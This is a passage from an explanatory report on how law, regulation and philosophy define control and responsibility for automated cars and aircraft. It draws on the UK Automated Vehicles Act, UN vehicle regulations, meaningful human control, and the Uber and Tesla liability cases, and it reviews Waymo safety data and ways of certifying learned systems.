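Such a system exercises "dynamic control", which the amendment defines as "all the real-time operational and tactical functions required to move the vehicle". These include watching the road, responding to events and signalling. The definition covers almost the same ground as SAE International's dynamic driving task and likewise leaves out the choice of destination. A system that drives its passenger to the wrong airport can therefore still exercise full dynamic control. The definition also sets no standard for how well the system must drive; the technical regulations contain the safety requirements.

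The article also applies only in countries that have passed the necessary laws, so a car that may run without a driver in one country needs one when it enters a neighbouring country without such laws. The United Kingdom had not accepted the amendment when its government presented the text to Parliament in October 2021.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses different words for the two meanings of control. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Control here means "control of the motion of the vehicle", which is control as influence. The Act covers harm separately with the word "safely", which means travelling "to an acceptably safe standard". To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be capable of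 travelling autonomously, safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car that steered itself into a wall would fail the test on safety even though it had controlled its own motion.

The reference to monitoring excludes most of the automation now on sale. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a car does not travel autonomously if somebody has to watch it to keep it safe or legal. A Level 2 car may do all its own steering and braking on a motorway, but the person at the wheel is still legally its driver.

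Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person at the wheel of an authorised car becomes a "user-in-charge" when its self-driving feature is switched on. She is in the car and "in position to exercise control", but is not controlling it, so the law now recognises Smith's distinction between having control and exercising it. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, but loses this immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to, or walks away after it has parked illegally. For other purposes she still counts as the driver, so she must be qualified and fit to drive.

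When the person in charge has to take over driving, the car issues a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to do so. Ministers must set requirements to ensure that anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough to prepare to drive. The car must keep driving safely during that period, alert her when it ends, and respond safely if she has not taken over.

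Suppose the period is 10 seconds.

| What happens | Is she liable for the way the car was driven? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light 5 seconds after the demand | No |
| She takes over after 8 seconds, drives as well as anyone could, and crosses a solid white line because of the course the car had set | No |
| She takes over after 8 seconds and steers carelessly into another car | Yes |
| She ignores the demand, and the car runs a red light after 15 seconds | Yes, unless the car breached its duty to cope safely when she did not respond |

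In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not run out. The exception in the last row is easier to use, because she needs only enough evidence to raise it, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it does not apply.

Criminal responsibility can therefore pass to her at a fixed moment, although her ability to avoid harm returns gradually. To give the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator enough time, the car would have to detect almost half a minute ahead that it was going to reach its limits. The requirement that the car cope safely when a person doesn't respond is meant to cover such cases. It helps less if she takes the wheel promptly but doesn't yet understand the traffic around her. Under the Act, her driving is then judged against that of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances", and courts will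 have to decide whether those circumstances include that she was allowed to read a newspaper ten seconds earlier.

Responsibility for the driving itself moves to an organisation. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the test. The entity faces civil penalties if it does not meet its obligations. On a journey that needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

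The provisions on authorisation and on the user-in-charge were not yet in force in June 2026. The government aims for full implementation in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The draft statement, published in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which the Department for Transport considers higher than that of an average driver. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supports that standard in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and asks for more guidance on applying it.

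The second of the draft's ten principles is that self-driving vehicles "should maintain control over the vehicle at all times". Control here includes driving smoothly, safely and stably when something unexpected happens. The principle gives "control" a wider meaning than the Act does. A car that lurches dangerously between lanes controls its own motion under the Act but would not satisfy the principle.

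In July 2026 ministers also laid regulations before Parliament that reserve marketing terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for authorised or listed vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading marketing can persuade drivers that they don't need to watch the road. A seller who breaks the rules could face up to two years in prison. Accurate names may help, though some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments expected too much of the car even after explicit instructions.

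### United Nations vehicle regulations

The United Nations regulations, which European countries, Japan and many others use to approve vehicles, also depend on whether the person has to watch the road.

| Regulation | What the machine does | What the person does | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 171, driver control assistance systems | Helps with steering and speed | Drives, watches and remains responsible | In force since September 2024 |
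| No. 157, automated lane keeping systems | Drives on motorways | Stays ready to take over on request | In force since January 2021 and since extended |
| New regulation on automated driving systems | Performs the whole driving task under the conditions it is designed for | Nothing, in a fully driverless vehicle | Adopted in June 2026 and not yet in force |

Under the first of these, the driver controls the car and the machine assists her. The car must check that she is engaged and warn her with increasing urgency if she is not. These checks show that she is in a position to exercise control, but not whether she would avoid the harm.

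Prime Mover Magazine's *UN adopts first binding regulation for level 3 autonomous trucks* describes an active lane-keeping system as "in primary control of the vehicle". The phrase suggests that the driver keeps some secondary control. Her remaining duty is to be able to respond to a takeover request. The UN regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The car must record when the system is active, which gives a court evidence of whether the driver or the system was driving the car.

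The new regulation is the first international one for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

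Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in use. The system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A machine and its maker can meet this standard for avoiding harm with no person at the wheel, whereas controllability under ISO 26262 depends only on what people can do.

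Approving a vehicle does not settle who is responsible for it in traffic. A separate UN body, the *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) on the use of automated vehicles, is working on that question and met in Geneva in December 2025.

### The pilot in command

Aviation law makes one person, the pilot in command, responsible for each flight. Under American rules, she is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency she may break any of the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air make her responsible for following them "whether manipulating the controls or not".

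This rule gives the captain authority regardless of how much influence she has at a given moment. She is still in command while asleep in the crew rest area of a long-haul flight. Final authority does not mean that the aircraft will do whatever she asks, as Airbus's hard limits and the Lion Air crash both show. Lawmakers gave pilots this authority so that somebody on board could act to save lives, but the rule cannot give a pilot the time, information or working controls she would need.

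The American rules for small drones give a "remote pilot in command" the same final authority as the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft, and require that she be able to direct the drone. Without a waiver, she may fly only one at a time. She must also ensure that the drone will pose "no undue hazard" to people or property if she loses control of it for any reason, which she can do by keeping it away from crowds. This requirement applies even after she can no longer influence the drone, so she can meet it only by planning beforehand.

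European Union law defines a remote pilot partly by the power to intervene. When a drone flies automatically, the pilot must monitor its course and remain "able to intervene and change the course at any time". If the pilot cannot intervene, the operation counts as autonomous. British law, by contrast, treats a car as travelling autonomously even when a user-in-charge can intervene at any moment, provided that nobody is watching the road in order to do so.

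In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for drones that fly out of sight of their operators. The rules would drop the traditional role of pilot in command. The drones would largely fly themselves. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of a company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and step in when necessary. As in the British scheme for driverless cars, the main responsibility would rest with an organisation.

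### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have asked who should answer for what an automated system does, and why. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. According to Smith, the phrase's original proponents wanted at least adequate information, positive action by a person and accountability for each attack.

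Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, then both at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which requires that an action come from a process that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Their version has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
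- *Tracing*: its conduct leads back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what the system can do and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to touch the controls. The process that must respond to reasons is now the whole system of people and machines, and a person working in an office can meet the tracing condition.

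Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They arranged reasons on a scale by how directly each one bears on what the car does. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that distal reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons concern how it carries the strategy out. Society's values and norms are at the distal end of the scale, and a driver's intention to change lanes is near the proximal end.

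Suppose a driver who is late for a flight has set her Level 2 car to 110 km/h on a motorway. The car reaches roadworks, where people are working beside the lane and there is a temporary limit of 80 km/h that the car's software cannot read.

| Reason | Whose it is | Does the car respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in this lane at 110 km/h | The driver's, proximal | Yes |
| Catch the flight | The driver's, more distal | Yes, indirectly |
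| Do not kill anyone on the way | The driver's and society's | Only if somebody is in the car's path |
| Slow down where people are working | Society's, distal | No |

The car follows the driver's latest command exactly but still fails the tracking condition. If it slowed to 80 km/h by itself, it would go against her setting but respond better to other reasons she holds. An automatic override can therefore increase meaningful human control, a conclusion that is hard to support if control means only moment-to-moment influence.

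Tracing can fail in the same car. It requires a single person to understand both the system's limitations and their own responsibility for the outcome. The driver knows that she is responsible, but may believe that the car reads temporary signs. An engineer at the manufacturer knows that it does not, but may regard the outcome as the driver's responsibility. The manufacturer could fix this by teaching the driver about the limitation, accepting responsibility for it, or preventing the system from operating in roadworks.

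Meaningful human control also differs from control as harm avoidance, because a tyre can burst even when the system tracks the right reasons and its behaviour can be traced back to a well-informed person. The harder problem is deciding which reasons are relevant. The driver wants to catch her flight, the road workers want her to slow down, and the manufacturer does not want false alarms to annoy its customers. The scale helps designers list these reasons and the people who hold them, but it orders them by directness, not importance. Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can test whether the car tracks the right ones.

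### Turning the idea into requirements

Calvert accepts the common criticism that meaningful human control gives too little guidance to people who build systems. He quotes the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who wrote that abstract concepts "are of little use" if they ignore the circumstances in which people apply them. Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control and describe it as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on.

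Calvert reviewed work on weapons, driving and health care and combined it into a general framework. The framework breaks a system into parts and links each part to the people who can affect it, from the operator to the regulator, whereas frameworks for weapons had tended to concentrate on the operator. He and his colleagues had earlier presented a method for scoring how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. They also proposed a design process in which designers and regulators can change the system or its rules based on experience, and drivers can gain skill through practice and training.

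Another approach, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, uses if-then rules. The "if" part describes what a weapon is doing, where and how, and the "then" part specifies the human control it needs. They distinguish three policies, all of which have counterparts on the road:

- *Boxed autonomy* confines the system to limits that people set, as an operational design domain does.
- *Supervised autonomy* has people monitor the system and intervene when needed, as at Level 2.
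- *Denied autonomy* reserves every critical event for a human.

The Tempe crash shows that reserving a decision for a person achieves little in traffic if the person cannot make it in time. Uber's braking delay left the decision to an operator who was not looking.

Liu and Xu's proposal has the same difficulty. It would let AI systems decide low-risk matters, have people supervise moderate-risk ones, and leave high-risk decisions to people, with AI only assisting. But emergency braking is a high-risk decision, and automating it reduces crashes. A better rule would also consider how much time there is to decide and whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right.

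In a 2026 simulator study, George, Suryana and colleagues sent drivers towards a motorcyclist and looked for evidence of meaningful control in what the drivers did and what they reported feeling. Such measurements could help a designer choose between two steering systems, but they do not yet provide numerical targets like those in ISO 26262. An engineer deciding between a 7-second and a 10-second warning will learn more from takeover experiments than from the tracking condition. The tracing condition is more useful in practice at present, because it directs attention to whether anyone in the company knows what the driver has wrongly assumed, which those experiments leave out.

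### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, borrows the term for the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person, usually the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when a system over which she had limited control fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, the public focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

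Experimental evidence supports part of this. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people assigned blame for imaginary crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine had made an error, people blamed whichever had made it. When both had, people blamed the machine less than when it alone had erred. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

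However, blaming an operator is a mistake only if she had too little control to deserve it. Elish's term describes that injustice but doesn't specify how much control is enough. Two American cases show why the threshold matters.

### The Uber operator

A county attorney in Arizona decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors there charged the operator of the company's test car with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, so no jury weighed her conduct against the company's. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

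The case fits Elish's description in some ways. Uber's decisions about software and staffing contributed to the crash, but only the person behind the wheel was convicted of a crime.

But she had more control than the Flight 447 pilots. Her brake worked, and if she had been watching the road, as her job required, she probably would have had enough time to make a difference with it. On the influence definition, she had control throughout and did not use it. On the harm-avoidance definition, whether she had control depends on which facts about her we hold fixed. If she could have kept watching, she could have prevented the death. But if long hours beside a machine that nearly always works make lapses like hers predictable, she was less able to prevent it than her job description implied.

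Tracing is more useful because it does not require a single culprit. The crash can be traced both to an operator who knew her role and to a company whose engineers understood, or could have understood, what their software would do in an emergency. The conviction was therefore not a clear case of blaming someone who had no control. It resembles a crumple zone in that only the operator was criminally punished.

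### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The driver accepted that he was at fault, but testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

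In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The driver had a great deal of influence over the car, since his foot determined its speed and he could have stopped it if he had been looking. A court that considered only the last few seconds could have assigned him all of the blame. The jury also considered why he was not looking, and held the manufacturer partly responsible for that. Awad and colleagues' worry that juries would be lenient toward manufacturers did not come true here, although one verdict is little evidence about juries in general.

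The jury's percentages divide legal fault and do not measure control. They must add up to 100%, but two parties' causal contributions need not, as the ResQu formula shows. The verdict supports the conclusion that a company can share responsibility for a driver's failure to use the control she has, but it does not show that Tesla had a third of the control over the car at the moment of the crash.

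British law would not have given either driver the immunity of a user-in-charge. Both were supposed to be watching the road, so neither car was travelling "autonomously" in the Act's sense. The immunity covers only people whom the law allows to look away, which excludes the supervising driver, who must make up for the machine's mistakes and is the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone.

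## Why semi-autonomous designs persist

Most automated cars on sale still depend on a supervising driver, although driverless vehicles now carry paying passengers and freight every day.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts its new total at 14 cities. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The internet company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in China in October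 2025.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in its five longest-running areas by June 2026. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. By its count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured anyone, though the reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type.

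| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In some of them, another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could do little to avoid.

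*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, covering every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with the reductions at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of types doesn't show how often driverless cars crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance.

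The comparison has limits. Waymo analyses its own record, though it publishes the data and took part in peer-reviewed studies of the method. The figures leave out motorways, where people use much of the supervised automation on sale, and come from cities with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how a Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

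Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the American company Aurora launched its second generation of them and had a network of 10 driverless routes (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). By October it claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles (Financial Express, *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*). Its rival Kodiak had completed 93% of the safety case for long-haul driving and planned to start by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

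Most makers of private cars still rely on the driver to supervise. Tesla's most advanced system has "Supervised" in its name, and General Motors and Ford sell hands-free systems that require the driver to watch the road. A few makers tried Level 3. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later in two American states. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, shelved a Level 3 system in 2025, and Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026. Reports of both decisions cited high costs and weak demand. General Motors has announced a car for 2028 that will let its driver look away.

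Airliners still have two pilots. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It was concerned that a lone pilot could fall asleep or become ill, and would have no colleague to cross-check her work.

In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, with nobody on board for about 12 minutes while a pilot supervised from the ground. Two uncrewed jets that the US Air Force intends as wingmen for its fighters first flew in August and October 2025. They are meant to fly themselves while a person makes the most important decision, whether to use weapons, so they too are semi-autonomous.

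### Rare situations

Each kind of strange event on the road is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A driver may never meet a particular kind, but she will meet one of the 1,000 every 10,000 miles on average. If engineers teach the car to handle 900 of them, it will still meet one it can't handle every 100,000 miles on average.

A large fleet encounters such events often enough to learn from them. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so they would encounter each of the 1,000 kinds every two or three weeks. But finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children cross, and NHTSA documented Waymo cars driving past them in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled its software and said it had fully deployed a correction by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA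 opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Growth in the fleet could partly explain this. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

A driverless taxi company can avoid many hard cases by choosing where and when to operate. It can leave out a mountain road or stop taking bookings in a snowstorm. A car buyer expects her car to work on the mountain road. If the automation can handle only some of the roads she uses, the maker can either sell her a car that can't make some journeys or add a steering wheel so she can drive the rest herself. Adding the wheel is far cheaper than extending the operational design domain to every road in the country.

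A similar argument applies to aircraft, except that pilots encounter the surprises in flight. Neogi and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how pilots fail much more closely than how they succeed. Designers therefore have little data for building a machine that can cope with unexpected events. Neogi and colleagues expect electric vertical take-off aircraft to rely on people to handle such events for the foreseeable future.

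### Showing that a machine is safe enough

Even if a driverless car were safer than a person, its maker would have to show it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how much driving that would take. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The reasoning is the same as for the number of drivers in a controllability test. If R is the human chance of completing a mile without a death, a maker that wants to claim with confidence C that its car does at least as well must drive it n miles without a death:

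n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and they concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone.

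Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and its total must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But the formula assumes no deaths, and each death that counts raises the mileage required. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

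| Deaths | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame, so leaving out the deaths that other drivers caused would favour the machine, even though few people would say that an empty, stationary car had failed. Counting them all can be unfair to the machine. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A fleet that counts every crash its cars are in should be compared with the second rate, but the national death rate resembles the first. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test its effect on deaths separately.

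Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than people. If h is the human death rate and r the fleet's true rate, their formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = r × (2.487 / (h − r))²

For a fleet that is 20% safer, the formula gives about 11 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right when the improvement is large. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million that a perfect record would need. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the bell curve.

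Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that engineers should ask how much the miles driven add to their earlier confidence. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a car has a tenth of the human death rate and a 10% chance that it has double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has double the human rate falls to 1.4%. Kalra and Paddock's first formula would give only 66% confidence that the car matches human drivers. The stronger result depends on the engineers' earlier confidence, though, and a regulator may not share it.

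Injuries are more common than deaths, so a change in their rate can be detected over fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo's reduction is much larger. Lack of proof is therefore now a weak reason to keep a driver in city taxis, though it is still a strong one in lorries. At average American rates, vehicles would cause about 0.4 reported injuries and 0.005 deaths over 500,000 miles, so one would expect a clean record over that distance from ordinary drivers too.

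One fleet's safety record does not transfer to another company's car, or fully to the next version of its own software. Waymo pools the results of all its software releases and relies on a separate safety case to approve each new one. A carmaker that keeps the driver responsible avoids most of this work because it only needs to show that the driver and the car are safe together.

### Certifying a machine that has learned

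The target in aviation is harder to meet. Regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than once in a billion flying hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

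Engineers have never proved software safe in that way. Under DO-178C, they trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they also test each condition that can change a decision. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, doesn't fit this method. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and none of them corresponds to the requirement "recognise a runway". The network may also be right about two pictures and wrong about a third that looks much the same to a person.

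EASA's 2024 guidance replaces part of the tracing with "learning assurance". The applicant must show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, that the network performs well on data not used in training, and that people can understand its output well enough for their task. The guidance covers machines that assist a person or work in a team with one, and leaves more independent machines for later. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The American regulator's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning.

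Mathematical proof can help verify small neural networks. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University analysed networks built to give collision-avoidance advice to drones. Each had a handful of inputs and 300 neurons in its inner layers. The researchers proved that several of the networks gave suitable advice throughout ranges of situations, not only in tested cases. Such proofs are far harder for a network that looks for a runway through a camera, because it has hundreds of thousands of inputs.

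The alternative to checking a neural network directly is to let it act only within limits that a simpler, conventionally certified system enforces. If the network commands a descent below a safe height, the simpler system blocks it. This works where engineers can state the limits exactly, but a rule for recognizing a runway is as hard to write as the network is to check. Today a pilot confirms that the shape ahead is a runway. As long as regulators begin with machines that assist people, the first learned systems in airliners will operate alongside a pilot, regardless of what they might be able to do alone.

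Cars have no such numerical target for driving as a whole, which helps to explain why learned software reached the road first. Human driving results in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 per billion hours at 25 mph. The comparison is rough because the aviation limit applies to each type of failure, but it shows that a machine must be far more reliable to replace a pilot than to replace a driver.

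### Stopping a car and landing an aircraft

A car whose main computer fails can usually stop within seconds, but an airliner over an ocean may be three hours from a runway. Suppose each has a backup that fails once in 10,000 hours. If the car needs 10 seconds to stop, the chance that its backup fails in that time is about 1 in 3.6 million. Over the aircraft's three hours, the chance is about 1 in 3,300. The aircraft therefore needs a far more reliable backup, several backups, or a person who can improvise for three hours.

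Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, can automatically pick an airport, announce the plan by radio, land and stop the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined aircraft in Colorado after a loss of cabin pressure. But Autoland relies on a working aircraft, whereas the crews in Neogi and colleagues' examples were dealing with equipment that had broken, often in ways that no procedure covered.

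Stopping a car isn't always safe either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but the car did not detect that she was underneath. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

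A driverless taxi on a city street usually has an acceptable fallback. On a motorway, a car with weak fallbacks, which Shinde and colleagues call poor transferability, may have to stop in a fast lane. A lorry takes longer to stop and is harder to move out of the way. Motorways are therefore one place where a person in the driver's seat is hard to replace, if she is ready to drive.

### Help from a distance

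Driverless services still rely on some people, who now work remotely instead of in the car. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish two kinds of remote work. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from an operator station. In *remote assistance*, the car drives itself, and a person gives it information or advice when it meets something it can't manage, for example by marking a route around an obstacle. Waymo uses remote assistance.

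Remote assistance can fail, as it did in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the Waymo drove past. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus while it was stopped. The assistant was in Michigan and was not driving the car, but the answer determined what the car did.

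Remote staff can do much less about an imminent collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 metres during a 0.3-second delay between the camera capturing an image and the command reaching the car. If the assistant takes another 1.5 seconds to react, the car has travelled 25 metres. Later that January, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked but struck a child who ran out between waiting vehicles, causing minor injuries. Only the car could have prevented the collision, but a remote assistant helped afterwards by calling the emergency services and then telling the car to move to the kerb.

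Brettin and colleagues examine what happens when a remote operator loses the connection to a driverless car. The operator might be guiding the car through roadworks it is not designed for when the signal drops. The automation is outside its design domain, so nobody can count on it to stop safely. In an earlier simulation of a city street, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line without checking the surroundings could be unsafe when another car was following. Because nobody can guarantee the connection, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without it.

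Companies publish little about how often remote staff step in. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received help 2–4% of the time. At 3%, 100 cars would need three assistants on average, a large saving over 100 drivers. But on some days many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote assistants. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still in the street, whereas drivers in each car would have handled the junctions simultaneously.

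Delay and lost signals matter more in the air. Satellite links delay commands to large military drones by more than a second, so crews near the runway have often handled take-off and landing. A pilot on the ground also can't help if an electrical fire cuts the radio link.

### Price, liability and regulation

The technical explanations fit aircraft better than private cars. Airlines would save a lot of money by flying with one pilot instead of two, but they still have not been able to show that it is safe. Mercedes, however, paused a system that had already been approved to let drivers look away from the road, so something other than technical difficulty must have mattered in that case.

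Cost is the most likely reason semi-autonomous designs persist. Suppose the equipment for driverless operation costs $100,000 and lasts five years. That comes to about $7 an hour on a taxi that works 3,000 hours a year, which is less than a driver's wages, but about $67 an hour on a private car driven 300 hours a year, where the equipment replaces an unpaid driver. Supervised automation needs fewer sensors and backups and still relieves the owner of much of the tedium of driving.

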